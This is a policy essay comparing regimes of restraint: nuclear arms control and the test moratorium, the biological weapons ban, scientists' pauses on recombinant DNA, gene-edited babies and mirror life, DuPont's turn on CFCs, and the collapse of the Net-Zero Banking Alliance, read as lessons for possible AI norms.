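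New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump called the offer a "good idea" but never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia is behaving like an actor in an assurance game, or at least wants to appear to be. The United States has its own reason for caution. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told senators that if Washington began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could do so faster.

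A replacement would be harder to negotiate because there are now three critical states instead of two. American officials want a deal that covers China's growing arsenal as well as Russia's short-range weapons. China had about 600 warheads in early 2025, and its disarmament ambassador insists that the United States and Russia make cuts first. A cap that both of those countries accept may still leave the United States worried about China.

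Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that arms-control dialogue would resume, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

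### The test moratorium

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, before they largely stopped, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The Soviet Union, Britain, the United States, France and China held their last acknowledged tests between 1990 and 1996. In September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), and 188 states have signed it.

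The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named states with nuclear technology must all ratify it first. Eight of them never have: the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. A ninth, Russia, ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet the only states to have openly tested since 1996 are India and Pakistan, both in 1998, and North Korea, six times between 2006 and 2017.

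Self-interest explains much of the restraint on nuclear testing. The United States has data from more than a thousand tests and can check its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports experts' view that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. China, which has acknowledged only 45 tests, would probably learn more from its next one than the United States would. An American president who wants to keep the lead should therefore want every country to refrain from testing.

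Pressure from abroad has also mattered. When France resumed testing in 1995, it met protests and boycotts around the world, and it stopped after six of the eight tests it had planned. India and Pakistan faced sanctions after their 1998 tests and soon announced moratoriums. The testing norm probably held because violators were shamed and because the most experienced testers gave up little by following it.

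It also helps that most nuclear explosions are hard to hide. A worldwide network of sensors detects seismic waves, sound in the air and the oceans, and radioactive particles and gases. It picked up North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton (the equivalent of 1,000 tons of TNT). But a country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In ideal conditions this reduces the seismic signal about seventyfold, so one kiloton looks like about 14 tons. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, October 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to spot.

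Very small explosions may go undetected, or be mistaken for an earthquake or a chemical blast. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site, but the CTBT allows this only once it is in force. This gap is now the main threat to the moratorium. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, but the Arms Control Association calls the available data inconclusive.

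In late 2025, Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the department does not test nuclear weapons, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify whether he meant explosions. Trump justified his threat by accusing Russia and China of testing secretly. Both denied it, though Russia also threatened to resume testing (Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). None of the three defended secret testing as legitimate, which suggests that the norm against testing still has force.

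A false accusation of testing could destroy the norm against testing as effectively as a real test if a government believed it and responded. In 2005, civil-society experts suggested that nuclear-armed states adopt confidence-building measures at their test sites, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature. By October 2026, Washington and Beijing were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). The Arms Control Association reported that month that no state was openly violating the test ban.

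### Fewer owners than expected

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. The main legal barrier is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises the five states that had tested by the start of 1967 and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

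The critical states had good reason to support this norm, since they could keep their own weapons and would face fewer nuclear rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore worked on the treaty together in the middle of the Cold War. Many of the states that gave up the option of nuclear weapons received protection in return. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. American guarantees made restraint easier for countries such as Japan and Germany, and doubts about those guarantees could make it harder again.

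Inspections are also under strain. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the UN's nuclear agency says it has lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's enriched uranium, while Tehran says war made inspections impossible.

### A ban without the owners

Many states without nuclear weapons think the five nuclear-weapon states have broken their promise to disarm. In July 2017, 122 of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which forbids its members to develop, test, possess or stockpile the weapons. They deliberately went ahead without the nuclear-armed states, much as the landmine campaign had gone ahead without the largest users of mines.

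By the theory's rough one-third rule, the ban should have tipped years ago, since more than a third of states had signed or joined it within two years. A majority had done so by September 2025, when the total reached 99 (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold*, 2025). The Ban Monitor counted 101 of 197 states by November 2026. Two more states in fourteen months is hardly a cascade, although the Monitor finds that ratifications in recent years have roughly kept pace with those of the NPT and the biological weapons ban at the same age.

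None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither has any of the 33 umbrella states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. The members' share of the world's warheads has therefore been zero from the start, and it will stay zero however many non-nuclear states join. Joining also requires little of most members. All 54 African states support the treaty, for example, but none has nuclear weapons to give up and most already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Support is weakest in Europe, which has most of the umbrella states and where 33 of 47 states oppose the treaty.

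The two treaties also show that entry into force is a poor proxy for a norm's tipping point, although Finnemore and Sikkink had suggested it might serve as one. The prohibition treaty needed only 50 ratifications, which could come from any states, and it entered into force in January 2021 without removing any warheads. The test-ban treaty is still not in force, but nearly every government that could test has stopped.

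Opponents say that the prohibition treaty is divisive and could undermine the NPT (NTI, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). Supporters reply that each new member adds to the political pressure on nuclear-armed states. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, members adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Tannenwald's history gives supporters some reason for patience, since non-nuclear states helped to create the taboo on use over decades. But nuclear-armed states rarely had much reason to use their weapons, so the taboo required less of them than the ban, under which they would have to give up weapons that they believe keep them safe.

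So far, the nuclear powers' public statements have moved away from disarmament. In 2022, the five NPT nuclear powers jointly endorsed the "ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons". Three of them repeated in a later declaration in Shenzhen that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that this declaration was weaker on disarmament.

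## Biological weapons and limits on biological research

The nuclear taboo restrained the use of nuclear weapons while governments kept building them. In biology, people have more often tried to stop one another from making something at all, which most proposed AI norms would also do. Governments agreed on one such norm, against biological weapons. Biologists led efforts to establish three others, on recombinant DNA, gene-edited babies and mirror life.

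### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. His reasons were mostly practical. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. A country with nuclear weapons also hardly needed them to deter anyone. Biological weapons were also cheap, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the White House, argued that the American programme was showing poorer countries how to make a weapon of mass destruction they could afford.

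The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins without a peaceful justification. The rule depends on purpose because a laboratory may need anthrax to test a vaccine. The treaty provides no inspectors, and even if it did, an inspector who found anthrax would have to work out what it was for. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

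Hardly any norm has wider formal acceptance than the ban on biological weapons. By March 2026 the Biological Weapons Convention had 189 parties, and only eight states were outside it. The treaty could not take effect until the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all ratified it, so the critical states were members from the start.

The Soviet Union, one of those three governments, was already breaking the treaty. According to Ken Alibek's memoir *Biohazard*, it spent the twenty years after endorsing the treaty building the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world. Alibek was second-in-command of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation at the centre of that establishment, which had more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The Soviet military mass-produced virulent smallpox (Chas, 2022). Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox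 be the weapons of choice in future?* reports a defector's account of a 20-ton stockpile of plague, which the military periodically replenished.

Outsiders had one good chance to discover the Soviet programme for themselves, in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected weapons work, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, including Meselson, whose team later disproved it. The defection in 1989 of Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, finally convinced the American and British governments. He revealed a programme ten times larger than their intelligence services had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected in 1992, and that year President Yeltsin admitted that the programme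 had existed and ordered an end to it.

### What the endorsements were worth

The treaty did have some effect on the Soviet government, which went to great trouble to hide its biological weapons program. Such concealment is evidence of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test. Concealment also reduced the value of the weapons, since a secret arsenal can't deter anyone. No government now claims a right to biological weapons.

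But the number of members was no guide to how many were complying. In the formula bx − c, x is the share of actors already restrained, and each government has to act on its own estimate of that share. Western governments underestimated the Soviet programme by a factor of ten, while Soviet weapons scientists widely assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme, when they had closed it. The treaty may even have made cheating more attractive, because once the United States had destroyed its stocks, the Soviet Union could be the only superpower with such weapons. That would make b negative, at least for Soviet planners.

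Low military value explains much of the compliance elsewhere. It was central to Nixon's decision, and most members had never had a programme to give up. Yet Soviet generals wanted plague and smallpox weapons even though their country, like the United States, had a vast nuclear arsenal. South Africa and Iraq also ran secret programmes in the 1980s. Military value was partly a matter of opinion, and an estimate based on American reasoning in 1972 would have been wrong about the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most.

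Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss determined cheats and expose drug companies' secrets. Inspectors could count nuclear missiles, but a biological weapons programme can look very like vaccine production.

### The moratorium of 1974

The Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s partly to apply modern genetics to weapons. In April 1974, a small group of American biologists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and decided to ask their colleagues to refrain from some of the same genetic research.

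Their concern was recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Berg convened the MIT meeting, and in July its members published an open letter requesting a moratorium. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the moratorium covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

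Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This can only describe laboratories whose work outsiders could see, though there is no evidence that Soviet laboratories breached the moratorium.

An earlier attempt at self-restraint failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and a few others asked their colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, so that Germany could not use it. The field was so small that a single laboratory was a critical actor, and when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris refused and published its results, the others soon gave up.

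In February 1975, Berg and his fellow organisers brought scientists from many countries to Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Time* put attendance at 134 and the National Library of Medicine put it at 150. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted many of the Asilomar principles in its guidelines of June 1976. It relaxed the guidelines in later years as researchers gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

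### Why biologists could stop

Katja Grace notes in her case study of Asilomar that the technology was only a few years old. Few laboratories could do the experiments in question, and their leaders knew one another. Several had signed the letter. A group that small could stop all at once, without anyone having to go first and hope that others would follow, so it didn't need a cascade.

Most of the American scientists also depended on the NIH for money. From 1976, the NIH could refuse to fund a laboratory that ignored its guidelines, so even scientists unmoved by their colleagues' disapproval had a reason to comply.

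Scientists also sacrificed little by complying. Only about seven months passed between the letter and Asilomar, and they lost little ground because their rivals were waiting too. They knew from the start that a conference would reconsider the matter. The guidelines that followed the conference set out what a laboratory had to do to carry out each kind of experiment. Young researchers therefore had to delay their work, but they did not have to abandon a subject, as an open-ended halt would have required.

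Scientists also had a self-interested reason to act, because if they did nothing, politicians might impose something harsher. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised debate on banning all recombinant DNA research, which would have stopped the work at Harvard and MIT.

The research was already attracting commercial interest during the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and one of its inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Three teams were soon racing to make insulin in bacteria. One of them, at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines in 1977 by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. It destroyed the results and repeated the work. A Harvard team had to go to a military laboratory in England to find secure enough facilities. Genentech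 built its gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover, and won in 1978. If Berg had written his letter that year, he would have been asking companies to give up a race for a valuable product.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it practical in the 2010s. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to attempt a pregnancy using the technique before scientists had shown that the technique was safe and society had broadly agreed to its use.

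Embryo editing is hard to make safe because CRISPR can cut in the wrong place, or edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a clean result is only weak evidence about the rest, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. More than a hundred Chinese scientists publicly condemned him almost at once, and the organisers of that month's international summit called his work irresponsible. A Chinese court convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. China had no specific criminal law against implanting edited embryos at the time, but in 2021 it made this a crime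 punishable by up to seven years in prison.

Panke and Petersohn argued that norms decay when violations go unpunished. This violation was punished promptly, and nobody is known to have repeated it in the following eight years, so the response probably strengthened the norm. The case is weaker evidence that scientists will police one another, because several Americans knew of He's plans and didn't report him, and the world found out largely because he wanted credit.

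Scientists have not agreed on how strict the norm should be. In 2019 a group that included Paul Berg and one of the inventors of CRISPR called for a global moratorium on clinical use, but other leading researchers declined to join. The organisers of the 2023 summit said that the safety evidence and the public debate were both incomplete. In the United States, the main legal barrier is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade. It prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, and would lapse if Congress did not renew it.

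### Start-ups and investors

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist with six years in the field, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing embryo editing towards the clinic until 2025, when several companies appeared. The three best known were Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. A co-founder of Manhattan Genomics told NPR (2025), "We draw the line at disease prevention." Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, invested in Preventive.

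The medical market for embryo editing is very small, because a couple at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually make several embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would pass the disease to every embryo. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biotechnology entrepreneur Max Berry showed a slide that read "Only for Enhancement" and suggested that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing could deliver this, because many genes affect intelligence, each of them slightly.

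If it could, the norm would have to survive a race among parents. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would edit reluctantly, because others were doing so and it seemed the responsible choice. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped organise the Berkeley meeting, wants the technology because he thinks AI is likely to destroy the world and hopes that a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing it.

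Two of the three companies, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, soon closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. The norm may have made it harder for them to raise money, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics. By September 2026 it was testing its technology on cells in New York, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). In *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026), the founder of Preventive says that preventive editing could be one of the century's most important health technologies if it proves safe.

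Origin promises to work only in the United States. Preventive has looked abroad, possibly to the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, according to a reporter interviewed by KQED. Berry said a well-funded team overseas could probably implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months. Because customers can travel, one permissive country may be enough to defeat the norm, no matter how many others have banned the practice.

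Other companies still have reasons to oppose the start-ups. In May 2025 three bodies representing the gene and cell therapy industry called for a ten-year global ban, which the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* describes as a significant development. The industry edits patients' genes in ways their children will not inherit, and a scandal over edited babies could damage its business. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the more precise editing methods, also forbids licensees to use them on the human germline. A patent holder can enforce that condition in court, so it is a stronger restraint than a scientific society's statement, but only in countries that recognise the patent.

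### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. It might then escape the viruses and amoebae that keep bacteria in check, as well as immune systems that evolved to recognise ordinary microbes. If it did, it could spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

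In December 2024, 38 scientists published this warning as *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a technical report of about 300 pages. They estimated that the organisms were 10 to 30 years away and argued that nobody should make them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Several of the scientists had previously had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, according to the research institute JCVI. Kate Adamala had been working on a mirror cell but changed course the year before publication, Common Dreams reported.

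Scientists had raised the danger in the journal *Science* in 1992, yet as late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that Chinese and European public funders supported related work. The later warning was much more detailed and came partly from people who were giving up their own research.

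This time the response was quick. In 2025, two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar that February, fifty years after Berg's. Several American funders have said they will not pay for such work. Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others could misuse.

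International bodies have so far offered advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), and in March the UN Scientific Advisory Board urged governments to set up guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. But Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium in February 2026, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe said that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be enough, but changed their minds when she took them through scenarios in which it failed.

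Almost nobody had to give up anything to support this norm. No company was selling mirror bacteria, and only a few scientists had planned their careers around making them. The commercial interest is in individual mirror molecules, which could make drugs last longer because the body breaks them down slowly. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," the paper that warned about the bacteria, supports continuing that work, so the drug industry has had no reason to object.

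The mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins, would be a harder test. It could make mirror drugs cheaper to manufacture, but it would also be a step toward mirror bacteria. Fady would prefer that nobody built one, but could accept it if nobody then put it into a cell. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that scientists and security experts agree now on which advances come too close to mirror bacteria. They would have to decide before knowing how dangerous the bacteria are. Simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on them, but it is less certain whether they could evade the immune system.

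### Money, visibility and timing

Commercial stakes and the chance of detection differed widely across the four cases.

| Case | Commercial stakes when the norm took shape | What would expose a breach | Known record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very small; the stakes were military | Defectors or an accident | A huge secret violation |
| Recombinant DNA | A first patent application, no products | Publications, colleagues and grant reviews | No known breach of the 1974 moratorium |
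| Heritable editing | Small in 2015, growing since 2025 | An announcement, an informer or a genetic test | One scientist, three children |
| Mirror life | None in the organisms, some in mirror molecules | Publications, funding records and orders for mirror DNA | No known attempt |

Recombinant DNA and mirror life support the view that a field is easiest to restrain when it is young, small and publicly funded. Few people in a young field have money or careers to lose, and the key people in a small field can meet in one room. A public funder can refuse to pay for research. Academics usually have to publish to benefit from a discovery, so secret work is pointless for most of them. Companies can profit from secrets and weapons laboratories depend on them, so neither has this reason to work openly.

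Public funding helps only if the funder wants restraint, and the Soviet state paid for all of Biopreparat. Being a young field isn't enough either. The first warning about mirror life, in 1992, had little effect, although the field was younger and smaller then than in 2024. Someone the field respected had to ask for restraint, preferably someone with something to give up. Two favourable cases can't show which condition mattered most, because both fields were young, small and publicly funded.

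Acting early also means acting on weak evidence. Undark describes this as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to govern before anyone knows what it will do, but too many people may depend on it by the time its effects are clear. Berg and his colleagues paused over dangers that never appeared. Being wrong was tolerable because the pause was short and the NIH could loosen its rules. Waiting for proof that mirror bacteria are dangerous could mean waiting until one has escaped and cannot be contained.

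## Ozone-depleting chemicals and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Most of the biologists who accepted limits on their research had no product to lose. Companies with established businesses have also accepted restraint, with very different results. In the 1980s the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, came to support a treaty limiting their own product. In 2021 the banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to cut the emissions they financed, but the alliance had closed by October 2025.

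### DuPont's long resistance

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, while campaigning against regulation. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that a senior executive told a Senate panel the theory was "purely speculative".

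Before the government acted, Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its products. Other consumer-goods companies followed. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols. European governments rejected the American approach, and DuPont and its American competitors lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

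The pressure then eased as scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4% and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont said it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" and supported a UN agreement to do so. It still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but said that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth in emissions. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how the announcement broke the industry's united front against international limits.

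Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later and agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. DuPont had wanted a limit on growth and did not yet accept that deeper cuts were necessary. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, quotes him as writing that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Three weeks later the company promised to phase out CFCs completely.

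### Why the company changed its mind

Scientific evidence best explains the timing of the 1988 promise. Between the refusal and the promise, a panel set up by NASA reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%. A DuPont scientist sat on the panel, and management accepted his recommendation within a week. An executive later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe found that management had already worked through the commercial implications in 1986.

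CFCs were a small business for DuPont. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the world market at $2.7 billion a year. DuPont's quarter of that was less than $700 million, or about 2% of its sales of roughly $30 billion. This made restraint easier, but it can't explain why DuPont changed its position, since CFCs had never been a large part of its business and it had still defended them for more than a decade.

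DuPont stood to profit from substitutes for CFCs. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, while the company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face fewer competitors. Customers could afford the substitutes because refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's price, but they would switch only if governments restricted CFCs. The substitutes eventually made more money than Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, according to *The ozone lesson* (Varchaver, 2007).

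DuPont could not have been sure of that in 1988. It thought replacements for the main refrigerants were at least five years away, and one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Electronics companies later switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

The best explanation for why DuPont wanted a treaty is that it feared American rules that did not apply to foreign competitors. By 1986, officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. DuPont's environmental manager and the head of the industry's lobby group both believed strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had already lost customers to Europe after one American ban. It preferred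 a weaker limit that also bound its rivals, and its support depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

Regulation and the prospect of substitutes probably moved DuPont in 1986, and new evidence made it go further in 1988. Competition may also have hurried the second decision. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs argued that if DuPont did not announce its withdrawal, other producers would announce theirs first, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. Two of the other four American producers soon said they would leave the business too, though the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* noted that neither gave a date.

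### The price of staying out

The American government had an easier decision than DuPont. According to Sunstein, the EPA estimated that the required cuts would cost the country $21 billion in 1985 dollars and prevent millions of deaths from skin cancer.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit to the United States | – | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |
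| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The EPA may have had an interest in making regulation look worthwhile, but the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the benefits were a small fraction of its estimate. The United States therefore gained from restraint whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage, since by 2100 growing use elsewhere would have destroyed nearly as much ozone as without U.S. action.

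Other countries had less reason to join. If rich countries closed their CFC factories, a country outside the treaty could build new ones and sell to everyone else. The treaty's trade rules removed much of that opportunity. The current text of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and stop importing those products from non-members, unless they formally objected to the list. A non-member could escape the trade bans by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits.

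The formula for the gain from restraint, bx − c, shows the effect of a trade ban. Here x is the share of countries that have joined and c is the cost of joining. Suppose c is 4, and staying out becomes more attractive as others join because the members' former customers need a new supplier. If b is −5, joining is never worthwhile, however many countries have joined. Suppose a trade ban then costs an outsider 15 when everyone else is a member, and proportionately less when fewer are. This raises b to 10, and the treaty tips once 40% of countries have joined.

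Members had a selfish reason to enforce the trade bans, because without them production would have moved abroad. Duncan Brack, who studied the treaty's trade provisions, reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether their main aim had been to stop this migration or to attract members. According to its publisher, Routledge, his study concluded that the provisions helped significantly to attract signatories. Other terms of the deal also encouraged countries to join. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to help pay for their transition. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

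The treaty also required ratification by at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world CFC consumption, before it could take effect. Its entry into force was therefore a better sign that the norm would work than it was for the nuclear ban, which any 50 states could bring into force. Membership became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

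### What the banks promised

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks, under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. It had nearly 150 at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025) reports that those banks held more than 40% of the world's banking assets.

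Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to reach net-zero emissions across their lending and investments by 2050, and to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Each bank set its own targets and chose its own customers. A bank could resign at any time, and no rule made it harder for a former member to do business with the remaining members.

The large American banks left first.

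| Period | Banks that left |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase, then Canada's largest banks |
| February to April 2025 | Macquarie of Australia and several large Japanese banks |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC and Barclays of Britain, and UBS of Switzerland |

In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the 1.5°C requirement, but banks kept leaving. *Zeroing Out* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that the alliance suspended its work in August and asked members whether it should end membership and become a source of guidance. They agreed, and it ceased operations on 3 October.

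### Antitrust threats and weak obligations

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply or boycott a customer. Republican politicians argued that banks were doing this to oil, gas and coal companies. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some lawmakers alleged membership itself broke antitrust rules. Texas officials were also reviewing whether members could keep underwriting the state's public bonds. In late November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, accusing them of using climate commitments to reduce coal production. Goldman Sachs left the alliance nine days later.

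The banks could reply that each of them decided independently whom to lend to. But that defence was strongest if the alliance required very little, in which case membership gave them little reason to risk a lawsuit. Even a bank that expected to win in court could have reason to leave, because years of subpoenas and lost state business could cost more than membership was worth.

Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that five of the six large American banks that left the alliance kept their 2050 goals, while Wells Fargo dropped its own. The Sierra Club, which campaigns against fossil fuels, judged the remaining targets too weak and found that the banks had continued to finance new fossil-fuel projects while they were members. The alliance's collapse therefore shows that public commitment fell sharply, but it is much weaker evidence that lending changed.

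### A cascade in reverse

The departures look like a successful norm's adoption curve turned upside down. The banks may have been responding to one another, as in a threshold model, or to a common shock that would have driven each of them out anyway.

The order in which banks left the alliance is consistent with a common shock. The six American banks left within five weeks, soon after Donald Trump's election and the Texas lawsuit. Canada's banks, several of which have large American businesses, began to leave just before Trump's inauguration. Banks with less to fear from American officials were slower to change course. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) reports that Singapore's three members kept their net-zero plans even after the alliance closed.

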